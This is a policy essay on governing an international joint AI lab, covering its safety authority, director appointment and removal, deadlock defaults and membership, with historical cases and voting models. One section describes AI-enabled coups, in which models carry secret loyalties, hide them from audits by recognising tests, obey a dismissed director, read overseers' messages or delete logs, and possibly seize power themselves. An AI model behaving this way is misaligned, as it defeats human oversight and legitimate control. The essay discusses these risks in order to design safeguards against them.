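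Staff in a joint lab might have less legal protection than company employees, because international organisations are usually immune from national courts. CERN's staff can take employment disputes to the International Labour Organization's tribunal. A joint lab would need a similar route, and a rule that anyone who had recently raised a safety concern could not be dismissed until the tribunal had ruled. These protections would not help an engineer on loan from a government that wanted a training run to finish, so the safety authority's own staff should not be on loan.

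### Capture, timidity and politics

The safety authority may not stay independent in practice. Its staff would work beside the engineers every day and might come to share their assumptions, and the director could reward friendly inspectors with better jobs later. Having outside evaluators repeat some of the tests would make a loss of independence easier to notice, and barring safety staff from joining the management for two years after they leave would remove one incentive to be lenient. Engineers may also test less carefully if they expect the authority to catch their mistakes, a risk that Schuett and colleagues raise about ethics boards. The managers should therefore have to present their own case for safety before the authority starts its review.

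An authority might also be too timid, because its head would become unpopular with nine governments by stopping a training run worth billions. States have left another strong power, the challenge inspection for chemical weapons, unused for decades. A short delay is easier to impose than a veto, so an authority with both powers is more likely to act early. An authority might instead block too much, because everyone would blame it for an accident but few people would notice if it wrongly held back a useful medical model. Publishing its forecasts and checking them later would reveal either bias.

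Governments could appoint loyalists to the safety authority, especially if each member had a seat on its board, which would then only repeat the council's votes. A single head who needed the support of seven governments would be harder for any one of them to control. CERN's convention forbids its staff to take instructions from governments. A joint lab should have the same rule, though the rule could not stop governments from pressing staff privately.

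The council should set the risk limits, and the safety authority should judge whether a model has crossed them. The strongest objection is that nobody elected the authority, so it should not overrule governments that answer to voters. That is persuasive about how much risk to accept, but weaker about whether a model has exceeded a limit that governments have already set.

Even this division leaves some room for judgement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a joint lab had to stop work once nobody could rule out a crossing, that finding would have been enough for a pause.

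### What an override should require

If governments keep the last word, they have to decide how hard overriding the authority should be. An earlier example had nine members, each with a 60% chance of recognising a dangerous model and a 10% chance of seeing a danger in a harmless one, and deployment needed seven votes. Suppose the authority objects to 80% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones, independently of the governments. With q votes needed for an override:

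chance of deployment = (chance of no objection × chance of at least seven votes) + (chance of an objection × chance of at least q votes)

The last column uses the earlier figure for governments eager to finish, a 30% chance of recognising a danger.

| Votes needed to override | Harmless model deployed | Dangerous model deployed | Dangerous model deployed, eager governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 94.7% | 2.5% | 46% |
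| 8 | 93.8% | 0.8% | 25% |
| 9 | 91.9% | 0.5% | 12% |
| No override possible | 90.0% | 0.5% | 9% |

If seven votes can override the authority's veto, the veto adds nothing in this model, because deployment already needs seven. The authority could then change the outcome only by persuading voters. Requiring eight votes to override cuts dangerous deployments by about two thirds and blocks very few additional harmless models. A veto that cannot be overridden is hardly safer than one that takes all nine votes to override, and it blocks more harmless models. The authority is most useful when governments are eager to deploy, provided its staff do not share their eagerness.

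If council votes are weighted, overriding the safety authority's objection should also require the support of a minimum number of states, so that the largest member cannot do it alone.

An override should also require written reasons from each government that votes for it, because a higher quota does not make governments explain themselves. After Griffin overruled his two officials, the public could judge his reasons. There should also be a short wait. A week would give governments time to read the authority's evidence and the authority time to respond to theirs.

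The rules could depend on how easily the members can undo a mistake. During training, the authority could call a two-week pause, as three council members together can. The council would need eight of its nine votes to deploy a model over the authority's objection, and all nine to release the weights against the authority's advice.

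## How should the director be chosen, supervised and removed?

The safety authority can stop a training run, but only the council can replace the director who ordered it. Replacing the director may be difficult, because the director will know the lab better than any government delegate does and may have the staff's loyalty.

### Open competitions and reserved jobs

CERN chooses its director-general by open competition. For the current term, it accepted applications until 31 May 2024, and a search committee then put forward three candidates, according to Physics World's *UK particle physicist Mark Thomson selected as next CERN boss*. The council chose Thomson that November and formalised the choice a month later. His five-year term began on 1 January 2026, nineteen months after applications closed. An AI lab could finish nine two-month training runs in that time, so its members would need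 a faster search.

When CERN announced Thomson's selection, it noted that he had been the UK's delegate to its council since 2018. That experience is useful, but it meant that the other delegates were judging a colleague. A joint lab could require delegates to leave the council before they apply to be director.

ITER got its first director through Europe's bargain with Japan over the reactor's site. The partners nominated Kaname Ikeda of Japan in November 2005, according to CORDIS's *ITER partners agree on management team*. They signed the founding agreement a year later. Ikeda's successor, Osamu Motojima, was also Japanese. By custom, every managing director of the IMF has been European, and every president of the World Bank has been American. The member that supplies most of a joint lab's compute would probably expect a similar privilege. An open shortlist would not remove that pressure,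 but the members would at least have to compare the favoured candidate with others.

The quota for dismissing a director matters as much as the quota for appointing one. CERN requires two thirds of all member states for both. In the imaginary five-member lab, a two-thirds quota for both would let A veto either decision. If the quota for dismissal were 51 and the quota for appointment stayed at two thirds, the other four could remove a director A supported, but A could then block every successor.

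### When the post is empty

The World Trade Organization had no director-general for six months from the end of August 2020. The United States opposed Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, whom most other members supported, and dropped its opposition only after Joe Biden's election, according to Third World Network. The members could not agree on an acting head either, so four deputies shared the work. A trade organisation can manage like this for a while, but an AI lab might have to decide overnight whether to stop a training run, and four deputies might disagree.

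CERN's convention lets the council appoint an acting director and set that person's powers. A joint lab should name a deputy in advance to fill this role, so that members do not have to choose one during a dispute. The deputy could carry out the approved yearly plan and pause work, but could not change the model specification. These limits would give members who were happy with the deputy less reason to keep blocking a permanent successor.

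### Terms and renewal

CERN usually appoints its director-general for five years. ITER's term is also five years, with one extension of up to five more, according to the wording in Law Insider's *Common use of The Director Clause in Contracts*. With a fixed term, the director leaves at the end unless members vote to renew. If a nine-member lab needs six votes both to dismiss and to renew, four members who distrust the director cannot force a dismissal but can prevent a second term.

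A short term gives members an earlier chance to replace the director, but it also gives a director who wants another term a reason to please governments. A single long term, as for the head of the safety authority, would avoid this but suits the director less well, because members could be stuck for years with someone who is merely bad at the job. A three-year term, renewable once, might be a reasonable compromise, since AI changes much faster than particle physics.

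Governments can also renew a director's term without much thought. In May 2000 the members of the OPCW, the chemical weapons organisation, gave its first director-general, José Bustani, a second term by acclamation, a year before his first ended. The organisation later argued that some members already had doubts about his management and had accepted him only because there was no other candidate. Bustani replied that a year was long enough to find one, and that the organisation had later taken only two months to replace him. A review and a secret ballot before each renewal would make such doubts harder to hide.

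### The ITER assessment

CERN's director-general submits an annual report and attends council meetings without a vote. Under CERN's rules of procedure, the director-general may attend even closed sessions and, as the council's secretary, sends out the notices for extraordinary sessions. If the AI lab copied these rules, its director would announce the meeting called to dismiss them and could attend all of it. The president of the lab's council should call such a meeting instead, and the director should attend only to answer questions.

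A council also needs information that the director has not prepared. ITER's founding agreement requires an independent management assessment every two years. Nuclear Engineering International reported that ITER's council approved the 2013 assessor, William Madia, a former head of two American national laboratories.

His team warned that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control", according to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues*. The team made 11 recommendations, including replacing Motojima and cutting the number of senior managers by at least half. According to Fusion Power Associates, it also called for a realistic schedule, stronger systems engineering, a better nuclear safety culture and less bureaucracy. The report was never officially published, and the public learned of its conclusions from an executive summary leaked to the *New Yorker*.

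The council received the assessment in November 2013. In February 2014 it unanimously approved reforms in response to every recommendation, including changes to its own work (ITER, 2014). Meanwhile, members of the US Congress were pressing for the United States to leave the project. Even so, the council did not replace Motojima as director-general until March 2015, when it appointed Bernard Bigot of France. Motojima's five-year term had begun in July 2010, so he left only a few months early.

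The assessment may also have blamed Motojima for problems he could not solve. Seven national or regional agencies supplied the members' parts for the reactor, and each had its own budget and contracts. In December 2013, Motojima asked the council for more authority to carry out his reforms (Motojima 2013). Bigot made full authority over the whole project a condition of taking the job, as he explained in *Pull together for fusion* (2015). The agencies kept their separate legal identities but began to work on an equal footing with the central departments. A new executive board brought all their managers together at least once a month.

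ITER's later delays make it hard to say how much this helped. The faulty vessel sections became public under Bigot, but the agencies and their contractors were involved in making them, and a stronger director might only have found the faults sooner. An AI lab whose members supplied its data centres would have a similar problem if each centre answered to its own government. The council could not fairly dismiss a director for failing to control those centres.

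A review every two years would also be too slow for an AI lab. An outside assessor could instead report twice a year to a small evaluation committee of council members, which would compare the director's forecasts with what happened. The council should publish a summary before the findings leak.

### The dismissal of José Bustani

On 28 February 2002 the United States, a major funder of the OPCW, asked Bustani to resign. It accused him of managing finances poorly, lacking transparency and destroying staff morale. Bustani has said that the United States really objected to his efforts to bring Iraq into the organisation, because international inspections there would have weakened the case for war.

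The US first asked the Executive Council to pass a motion of no confidence in Bustani. The motion failed because it needed two thirds of all 41 members, or 28 votes. It received 17 votes in favour and five against, with 18 abstentions, according to the ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232*. The US then called a special session of the Conference, in which all member states can vote. On 22 April the Conference dismissed Bustani with immediate effect by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions.

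Moving the vote from the Executive Council to the Conference changed how abstentions counted. In the Council, an abstention had the same effect as a vote against, but the Conference counted only votes for and against. The motion won 87% of those votes, although fewer than half of the 98 delegations that took part supported it, and it would have failed under CERN's rule.

Bustani appealed to the International Labour Organization's tribunal. The OPCW argued that the tribunal had no authority over a political decision by the OPCW's highest body, or over a director-general, because he was not an ordinary employee. The judges rejected both arguments. They held that ending an official's appointment early is an administrative decision, even when the reasons are political.

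The judges in Bustani's case accepted that the special session had been properly called, but they found the Conference's only stated reason, "lack of confidence", extremely vague. More fundamentally, they held that international officials need independence for their organisations to work properly, and that a fixed term protects that independence. If governments could end the term whenever they liked, the director would be vulnerable to pressure and political change. Dismissal might be justified for grave misconduct, but only after the director had been able to present a defence to an independent and impartial body. Bustani had answered the accusations only in front of the governments that were about to vote on his dismissal.

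In July 2003 the tribunal set the decision aside. It awarded Bustani his pay until May 2005, less anything the OPCW had already paid him for leaving, along with €50,000 in moral damages and €5,000 in costs. He had not asked for his job back, and his successor stayed. The ruling therefore protected his income and reputation but did not protect the organisation from a large funder. Bustani alleged that the US had threatened to withhold its contributions, and a few years of one person's salary would hardly deter a government willing to do that.

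A joint lab's treaty should state the grounds for dismissal, which would make a vague motion harder to pass. It could also let the council remove a director without proving misconduct, if a fixed supermajority of all members agreed and the director received full pay to the end of the term. A court might still rule against such a removal, because the judges in Bustani's case relied on general principles as well as on his contract. The director's contract should at least name the tribunal that would hear a dispute, as UNESCO's contract with its head has done since 1999.

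### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave little further explanation. The board had clear legal power to dismiss him, and the investors had no vote because the board belonged to a charity that controlled the company.

OpenAI's board reversed its dismissal of Altman within five days. Microsoft, the largest investor, had offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal. Many of the signatories also stood to lose money, because the company was planning to let staff sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. On 21 November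 OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four members who had voted against him left the board. A law firm that investigated afterwards found that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

Governments would have some advantages over that board. They could own the chips and buildings, and they could forbid their companies from hiring the whole staff. But if one member hosted most of the compute and supported the director, the others could vote to remove the director and still lose control of the lab. The risk is greater in Forethought's plan because the engineers would work for a contractor.

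The largest funder got its way at both the OPCW, where it opposed the director, and OpenAI, where it supported him. Two cases prove little, but a council that wanted to dismiss its director would be wise to find out first what its main supplier of compute would do, and to prepare an explanation for the staff. The OPCW lost its case in court because its reasons were vague, and OpenAI's board probably lost the support of its employees for the same reason.

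### A director with loyal machines

Staff could defeat OpenAI's board because the company could not operate without them. If AI agents did most of the research, the director might need few people, and staff would have much less power to stop the director by refusing to work. The central concern of *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is that AI could remove this check on people who seize power. They have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers and officials, who could refuse, but AI could do that work instead.

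They describe three ways this could happen. An institution's leaders could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey only them. Someone could train a model to have a secret loyalty, which it would hide from its users and might pass on to successors it helped train. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them for hacking, persuasion or planning that nobody else could match.

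A joint lab's director might be able to do all three. After a dismissal vote, the agents might keep following the old director's instructions, and the director might already have used them to read the delegates' messages or delete the logs that showed it. A reader's comment on the post adds that the plotters would have to trust the AI, with few people left to control it, so a misaligned system could easily take power for itself.

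Davidson and colleagues propose several safeguards. Model specifications and contracts should forbid AI systems from helping anyone seize power illegitimately. Developers should audit models for secret loyalties and secure their systems against insiders. They should be open about what their models can do and how they use their compute, and give several independent groups access to the strongest capabilities, so that no small group has exclusive access.

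These proposals suit a joint lab better than a company in one respect, because a council of rival governments has more reason to check the director than a company's own managers do. But the argument concerns AI more capable and independent than any that has run an institution, so it can't be tested against past cases. Audits might miss a hidden loyalty, especially if a model recognises when it is being tested. Giving more groups access to dangerous capabilities also gives more people the chance to misuse or steal them.

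A ban on helping with coups would also be hard to apply, because a model would have to determine who was legitimately in charge. If some members said a dismissal vote was invalid, as Iran and Russia said of the return of UN sanctions, the director and the deputy could each claim to run the lab. The specification should not leave that judgement to the model. It could require agents to obey the office of director instead of the person and, until the council's president had certified the result, to accept orders from either claimant only to pause or to preserve data. The safety authority should hold copies of the logs where the director cannot alter them. Keys held outside the lab could also stop a dismissed director from running the weights.

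### Rules for nine members

With one vote each, nine members might adopt rules like these:

| Step | Votes needed | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint | 6 | Open search; secret ballot; three-year term |
| Renew once | 6 | Outside review; vote held six months before the term ends |
| Suspend | 5 | On full pay, for 30 days; all access ends at once |
| Dismiss for misconduct | 5 | An independent panel has heard the director and found misconduct |
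| Dismiss for loss of confidence | 6 | Written reasons, a hearing, and pay to the end of the term |

Suspension has to come before the hearing, because a director who expected dismissal could copy the weights while preparing a defence. The tribunal's objections concerned dismissal, and a short, paid suspension followed by a hearing would probably satisfy them. Any three members can already pause training, so they would not also need the power to suspend the director, which would make the director easy to intimidate. A suspension should lapse after 30 days unless the council has dismissed the director, and members should need new evidence to repeat it.

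Ending the director's access would depend on people who normally take the director's orders. Those who manage accounts and logs should therefore report to the safety authority, and the director should not be able to close their accounts. The lab could rehearse a removal every year by shutting the director out for a day while the deputy ran the lab. Staff would find out whether any agents still ran under the director's name, and would get used to taking instructions from someone else.

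## What happens when the members cannot agree?

A council is deadlocked when no proposal before it can win the votes it needs. If nine governments dismiss a director and then cannot find six votes for a successor, someone still has to run the lab in the meantime. A training job on 20,000 chips also keeps running until it finishes or someone stops it. If the treaty has no rule for deadlock, the outcome depends on how an engineer set up the job, or on what the director or the host government decides to do. The treaty's default also has to work in practice, unlike the automatic stop that failed at OpenAI in September 2026.

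### Who gains from a bad default

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied "agenda setters", bodies such as school boards that alone can propose a budget, which voters can only accept or reject. If voters reject it, spending falls back to a level that the law fixes and the board cannot change. Voters therefore compare the proposal with the fallback, not with their ideal budget. Someone who wants modest spending on schools will vote for lavish spending if the alternative is none.

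In their model, as long as the fallback budget is below what the middle voter wants, lowering it usually raises the budget the board can get approved, and never reduces it. Most voters can therefore be better off if the board may levy some tax without asking them, because it can then no longer threaten them with having no schools at all.

The same thing could happen in a joint lab. Suppose nine members with one vote each have to decide how many chips to use for training next year. Their preferred numbers, in thousands, are 10, 20, 30, 35, 40, 45, 50, 60 and 70, and each member prefers whichever option is closer to its own number. A plan needs five votes to pass. Only the director writes the plan, and the director wants to use as many chips as possible.

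If the default is d, a member that wants a larger number m will accept any plan up to:

2m − d

The director needs the votes of the five members that want the most chips, and the member that wants 40 is the hardest of them to win over. If training stops without an agreement, so that no chips are allowed, this member will accept up to 80. If training continues under the last approved plan, which allowed 30, it will accept only up to 50.

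| Default | Result if the director writes the plan | Result if the most cautious member writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Training stops (0) | 80 | 10 |
| Training continues under the last plan (30) | 50 | 30 |

Stopping training when members cannot agree is a less cautious rule than it sounds, because it lets the director win twice as many chips as the middle member wants. It helps a cautious member who writes the plan just as much. The member that wants 10 can offer a choice between 10 and nothing, and all nine will take the 10. If the last plan stays in force by default, at 30, only two members would vote to cut it. Requiring seven votes to pass a plan would restrain the director more, allowing 60 if training stops by default and no increase if it continues.

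Evidence from Oregon supports the model. School boards there needed voters' approval for any budget above a legal limit, which depended on what the district had spent in 1916 and was often very low. If voters refused, the district fell back to that limit. From 1987 the fallback became at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this change sharply reduced the boards' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

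The original model assumes that a single vote settles the matter. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) instead lets the agenda setter make a series of proposals, each tailored to the policy left in place by the last vote. The setter then gets its favourite outcome whatever the initial default was. This result requires a wide range of possible policies, which a real yearly plan would probably provide because it also divides contracts and access among members. A sensible default is therefore not enough if only the director can make proposals. If any three members could propose a rival plan, and the council voted on the plans in pairs, 40 would beat every other number in the example.

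A member can also gain from a bad default it did not write. If joint training stops, a government with strong AI companies can move its chips to them, while a small member may lose its only access to a frontier model. The small member will therefore give up more than the other government to get training started again.

### ITER: a deadlock that hurt everyone

In December 2003 the six partners then planning the ITER reactor had to choose a site for it. Europe, China and Russia wanted Cadarache in southern France, while Japan, the United States and South Korea wanted Rokkasho in northern Japan. According to ITER's *28 June 2005* (2015), ministers met near Washington and announced that both sites were so excellent that they needed further evaluation. Experts met in Vienna two months later and planned another expert meeting.

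Winning over one government would have produced a majority of four to two, but the members did not want that because the project depended on all six. The deadlock began to ease in November 2004, when the European Union suggested building the reactor with China and Russia alone. ITER (2025) describes this as partly a threat and partly a real prospect. In the model's terms, it changed the default from no reactor to a reactor without Japan. Senior politicians, including heads of state, joined the talks, and the two sides aimed to finish before a G8 summit in July 2005. They agreed on Cadarache on 28 June, 18 months after the first meeting.

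The Ministerial Meeting for ITER's *Joint Paper* (2005) sets out the compensation. The host would pay half the construction cost and prepare the site. Japan would pay 10%, like the other partners, but could supply 20% of the components and 20% of the staff. Europe also accepted voting weights that would stop it from dominating the council, and promised to support Japan as the site of a later demonstration reactor. Europe and Japan would each spend 49 billion yen, then about €339 million, on fusion research in Japan.

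The paper refers only to a "host" and a "non-host". This could have let both governments agree on what the loser should get before they settled who had lost, though Japan may well have guessed by then that it would lose. Yasuo Shimomura, the leader of ITER's international team, said Japan gave way because it really wanted the project and more delay would damage it (Physics Today, *Deal Puts ITER in Europe, Compensates Japan*, 2005).

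Compensation would suit a dispute over where to put a lab's data centre, but it is a poor way to settle whether a model is dangerous, because a government that sincerely believed the model was dangerous might drop its objection in return for a contract. The delay was also tolerable for ITER because the reactor was still only a design.

### The WTO: a deadlock that suits one member

The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body has seven seats and needs three judges for each case. The United States has blocked appointments to it, and by December 2019 only one judge was left, according to *Developments around the WTO Appellate Body*, an account by Japan's trade ministry. A rule allowed departing judges to finish cases they had already started, but it did not help because one of the last two to leave refused, the Lowy Institute reported.

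Almost seven years later, the seats are still empty. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start choosing judges. The United States refused again, arguing that the body had created obligations that members never accepted, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The 132 members have little to offer in return, because the United States loses little when no judges are chosen. If it loses a case, it can appeal even though there are no judges to hear the appeal. Governments had made 25 such appeals by September, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026).

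Some World Trade Organization (WTO) members have got around the blocked Appellate Body by agreeing to arbitrate appeals among themselves. By March 2026, 61 members had joined this arrangement, according to EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* (Pahis, 2024) examines two awards, neither of which took more than 90 days. The arrangement binds only the members that join, and the United States had not joined when Pahis wrote.

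### The EU: last year's budget, one month at a time

If a year begins without a budget, Article 315 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the EU keep spending. Each month it can spend up to a twelfth of the previous year's amount under each budget heading, but never more than a twelfth of the amount in the new draft. The EU has used this rule several times. In 1988, when ministers could not agree on a draft budget, the rule took effect on 1 January, and a qualified majority of them could authorise extra money, according to Hansard (1988), the record of the British Parliament.

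The fallback keeps offices open but doesn't help members who want change. In 1980 farm spending exceeded the monthly limit, and ministers had to approve more (European Parliament, 1980). When the 2021 budget was in doubt, Agence Europe explained that the rule would carry over the 2020 amounts but could not fund new programmes or the pandemic recovery plan. Delay was therefore harder on governments that wanted the new programmes than on those that liked the old ones.

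### Ways to break a deadlock

A casting vote gives the chair an extra vote in a tie. It is quick, but it settles only ties, and a joint lab's most important decisions would need more than a bare majority. A casting vote could have ended the ITER dispute quickly, but three of the six partners would still have had to help pay for a reactor they had opposed. A tie-breaking seat for the European Commission, which Petropoulos and colleagues suggest, has the same limits.

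An outside tie-breaker, such as a panel of scientists, could rule within days if it already existed and could see the lab's data. Governments would probably accept its ruling on a factual question, such as whether a model had passed an agreed test, but would be less likely to accept its ruling on whose army the model may help. When ITER's partners disagreed about where to build the reactor, they argued about earthquakes and the distance to the nearest port, and expert meetings left them just as divided.

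Escalating a dispute to heads of government is useful for rare disagreements over membership or money, because leaders can trade a vote in the lab for something outside it and their delegates cannot. Leaders could speak within a day, but they would have little time to understand a test result, and a government that wanted to slow the lab could escalate every decision. The default should therefore stay in force while they talk.

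States readily accept mediation because they can ignore it. In October 2019 David Walker, a New Zealand diplomat acting as facilitator, drafted a decision to rescue the WTO's Appellate Body, but the body lost its quorum eight weeks later. A mediator can help when delay hurts both sides, as in the ITER dispute, but not much when one side can comfortably wait. For an AI lab, a one-week limit on mediation would keep the delay short.

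Arbitration binds states that have consented beforehand. A 90-day arbitration is quick for a trade dispute but longer than a two-month training run, so a joint lab would need arbitrators already in office and a deadline of about 72 hours. They could decide whether a trigger had been met or whether a vote was valid. Ordinary courts are too slow. The European Parliament sued the Council in December 1987 for failing to adopt a draft budget for 1988, and the court did not rule until 12 July 1988 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the Court of Justice, European Parliament/Council, Case 377/87*, 1988).

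Joint venture agreements between companies often provide for a forced buy-out if the partners cannot agree. One partner names a price, and the other must either buy or sell at that price, which gives the first partner a reason to name a fair one. This would work badly between states. No court could make a government hand over a data centre on its own territory, the richest member could nearly always afford to buy, and a seller with access to the weights might keep a copy. Valuing the lab would also take months.

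Expiry dates are the fastest device, because an approval lapses without a meeting or a ruling. They also mean that the members who want to keep an approval must find the votes, not those who want to end it. Since 1998 WTO members had repeatedly renewed a promise not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as software downloads. In March 2026 the United States wanted to make the promise permanent, while Brazil wanted two more years. A compromise of four years plus a one-year buffer also failed, and the promise expired, according to The Korea Herald's *WTO talks deadlock after Brazil blocks e-commerce deal*. By May, 60 members had agreed to keep the promise among themselves. The United States would have done better under a rule that kept the promise in force until members voted to end it.

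### A default for each decision

For a lab with nine equal votes, these defaults would leave few members able to profit from a deadlock:

| Decision | What happens without agreement |
|---|---|
| Budget | Last year's spending continues month by month, under the same headings |
| New run | For six months, the lab may start runs no larger than the last plan allowed |
| Run in progress | It continues up to its approved compute, unless a trigger or three members pause it |
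| Deployment or release of weights | The model stays inside the lab |
| Safety rule | The old rule stays in force; if no rule covers the work, the work waits |
| Vacant post | A deputy whom the council has already approved takes over at once |

The monthly budget would cover staff and electricity but not a new data centre, so members that wanted the lab to grow would have to bargain for it. Fixed budget headings would stop the managers from spending the safety authority's money on training.

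The default for new runs follows from the numerical example, in which falling back on the last plan gave neither the director nor the most cautious member much leverage. Like any limit on compute, this default would go out of date as algorithms improved, so the triggers and the safety authority's powers would still have to apply. It also becomes zero when the six months are nearly over, which gives the advantage back to whoever writes the next plan, so the right of any three members to propose a rival plan matters most then.

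When the safety authority has no head, its deputy head should have all the powers of the post. Otherwise, a government could keep the post empty to weaken inspections or, if work had to stop during a vacancy, to halt the lab. The deputy director's powers should stay narrower, as already proposed.

### Rivals that do not stop

The most serious argument against stopping work by default when members disagree is that each idle week helps outside developers, who may be less careful. Anthropic used a version of this argument when it dropped its promise to pause. The lab's members would be in a worse position than a company if they had also promised not to train frontier models at home.

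The damage from a deadlock depends on how long it lasts and how far the lab is ahead of its rivals. A lab four months ahead could lose two weeks without much harm. If a lab were level with its rivals and its members argued for a year and a half, as ITER's partners did, it would fall that far behind. The governments most afraid of falling behind would concede the most to restart training. A member with strong AI companies of its own could demand large concessions in return for its vote.

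The argument is stronger for some decisions than for others. Withholding a model's weights does not set the lab back in the race, since rivals could download them too. Keeping a model inside the lab loses income and users, but staff can still use it for supervised research. The argument is strongest for new training runs, so the proposed default lets runs of last year's size go ahead. Even then, the lab would fall behind within months if its rivals kept making their runs larger. A government that was content to fall behind could use that delay as leverage, as the United States has used the empty seats at the WTO. The other members would then need something to offer that government, as Europe had for Japan.

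## Who can join, on what terms, and how can a member leave?

Some deadlocks end only when the membership changes. The dispute over ITER's site began to ease when Europe suggested building the reactor without Japan. A council one vote short of a decision might also gain that vote by admitting a new member. Existing members will therefore judge applicants partly by how they would vote, so the founding treaty should set the terms of joining before anyone applies.

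### Tests for applicants

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compares how 15 AI governance bodies and agreements admit members. Four, including the G7's Hiroshima process, expect members to share certain values. Four others, including WAICO, which China proposed in 2025, are open to any sovereign state. The other seven are regional, require a certain capability or work as closed groups. None of the 15 trains models, so the comparison is weak evidence of whom governments would trust with a lab's secrets.

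Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that the lab's entry criteria could cover democracy, human rights and the rule of law, with stricter standards for full members. However, a government that meets these criteria when it joins may later stop meeting them. Forethought's plan mostly tests conduct. Any country can become a member if it buys equity and follows the rules. A non-member is "in good standing" if it has verifiably not tried to train a model above 10^27 FLOP without permission and has not attacked members. Neither plan requires applicants to prove that they can keep secrets, though a spy could easily steal the model weights from a friendly democracy with badly protected ministries.

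### Who votes on an applicant

CERN admits new members only if all existing members agree, and existing members must get three months' notice before the council discusses an application. ITER also requires unanimity, with six months' notice. Unanimity lets any member demand something in return for its vote or block the applicant, as France did when it kept the United Kingdom out of the European Economic Community in 1963 and 1967.

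Under Forethought's draft treaty, a willing applicant joins unless the members exclude it. Excluding an applicant is a major decision, so the US could not exclude China alone. But later members buy their equity in stages, and the timing of each sale is not on the list of major decisions. The US could apparently keep an applicant waiting by not selling it any shares.

Petropoulos and colleagues would give each applicant a "champion", an existing member that handles most of the negotiation before the final vote. This would save some time, but ratification in the applicant's own country is also slow. In May 2025, Chile signed its agreement to become an associate member of CERN, but it did not join until 2 April 2026 (CERN, 2026).

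A state that joins late also benefits from what the others have already paid for. CERN therefore charges newcomers a special contribution towards past capital spending and uses it to reduce the other members' payments. An AI lab could do the same but would have to allow for ageing equipment, since chips last about four years on average. If the lab had bought chips for €8 billion two years earlier, a newcomer paying a tenth of the costs might owe €400 million, a tenth of the chips' remaining value.

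CERN's founders could join without a vote on their admission, but then had the same rights as later members. In Petropoulos and colleagues' design, a supermajority of founders would have to approve any change to the policy on expansion. Under Forethought's proposal, founders would keep their separate say on major decisions and their access to the kill switches. These privileges reward states for taking the early risk. A large country that joined later, such as India, would probably resent them, but an end date would make them easier to accept.

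### Members, associates and observers

CERN has 25 member states and 11 associates, and Japan and the United States are observers, according to CERN's *Member States*. The council created associate status in 2010, CERN Courier reports. Associates pay a reduced contribution and can attend the council, the Finance Committee and the Scientific Policy Committee, but only full members can vote under the convention. Associates' citizens can apply for limited-duration staff posts and their companies can bid for contracts, according to Control Design's *Ireland becomes associate member state of CERN*.

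An associate can also decide not to become a full member. Cyprus was in the preliminary stage to full membership, but in July 2026 its parliament approved a move to ordinary associate status instead (Νεοφύτου, 2026, *Η Βουλή κύρωσε συμφωνίες για νέο καθεστώς της Κύπρου ως Συνδεδεμένου Μέλους*).

| Tier | Vote | What it may see or use |
|---|---|---|
| CERN: member | One | The programmes it pays for, staff posts, contracts |
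| CERN: associate | None | Council meetings, limited-duration posts, contracts |
| CERN: observer | None | Council meetings; the rest depends on separate agreements |
| Petropoulos and colleagues: full member | Yes, perhaps partly by investment | Models at the highest security level |
| Petropoulos and colleagues: partial member | None | Models that run in the cloud, non-sensitive research |
| Forethought: founder | By equity, plus a founder's say on major decisions | Profits, frontier chips, kill switches |
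| Forethought: later member state | By equity | Profits, frontier chips |
| Forethought: company | None | Profits |
| Forethought: non-member in good standing | Unclear | A share of profits, restricted access to models, trade in AI products |
| Forethought: any other country | None | No AI-related trade |

CERN's membership tiers have a limited effect on research. In 2021, 1,757 of the 11,175 scientists who used its facilities came from the United States, which has no vote, and everyone can read the results. An AI lab's tiers would mainly control access to its models. The most important distinction would be between members that can use a model on the lab's machines and members that hold its weights. Even members in the lowest tier should receive safety reports, since their citizens would be exposed to the models too.

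Forethought's plan lets companies hold non-voting shares because this would raise capital and make the project more acceptable to the private sector. Its draft treaty invites companies worth more than $1 trillion to become members, though smaller companies and individuals could also buy equity. A company without a vote could still lobby its own government. If the contractor that built the models also held shares, it would profit from an early deployment while supplying the test results that governments used to decide their votes.

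### How new members change the balance

Adding one member to a large organisation barely changes the voting. When CERN grew from 24 members to 25, the number of votes needed for a two-thirds decision rose from 16 to 17, and nine states could still block it. The effect is larger in a small lab. With weighted votes, a new member can even increase an existing member's influence, as happened with Luxembourg.

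Suppose the nine-member lab, which needs seven votes to deploy a model and three to pause a run, admits three more states. As before, each member has a 60% chance of recognising a danger and a 10% chance of wrongly seeing one in a harmless run or model.

| Members and rule | Dangerous model deployed | Harmless run paused at a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 9 members: 7 to deploy, 3 to pause | 2.5% | 5.3% |
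| 12 members: still 7 and 3 | 15.8% | 11.1% |
| 12 members: 9 to deploy, 4 to pause | 1.5% | 2.6% |

If the treaty sets a fixed number of votes to deploy and to pause, adding members makes the lab worse at both decisions. If it instead requires three quarters of the members to deploy and one third to pause, the larger council decides better than the original one, provided the new members judge as well and as independently as the founders.

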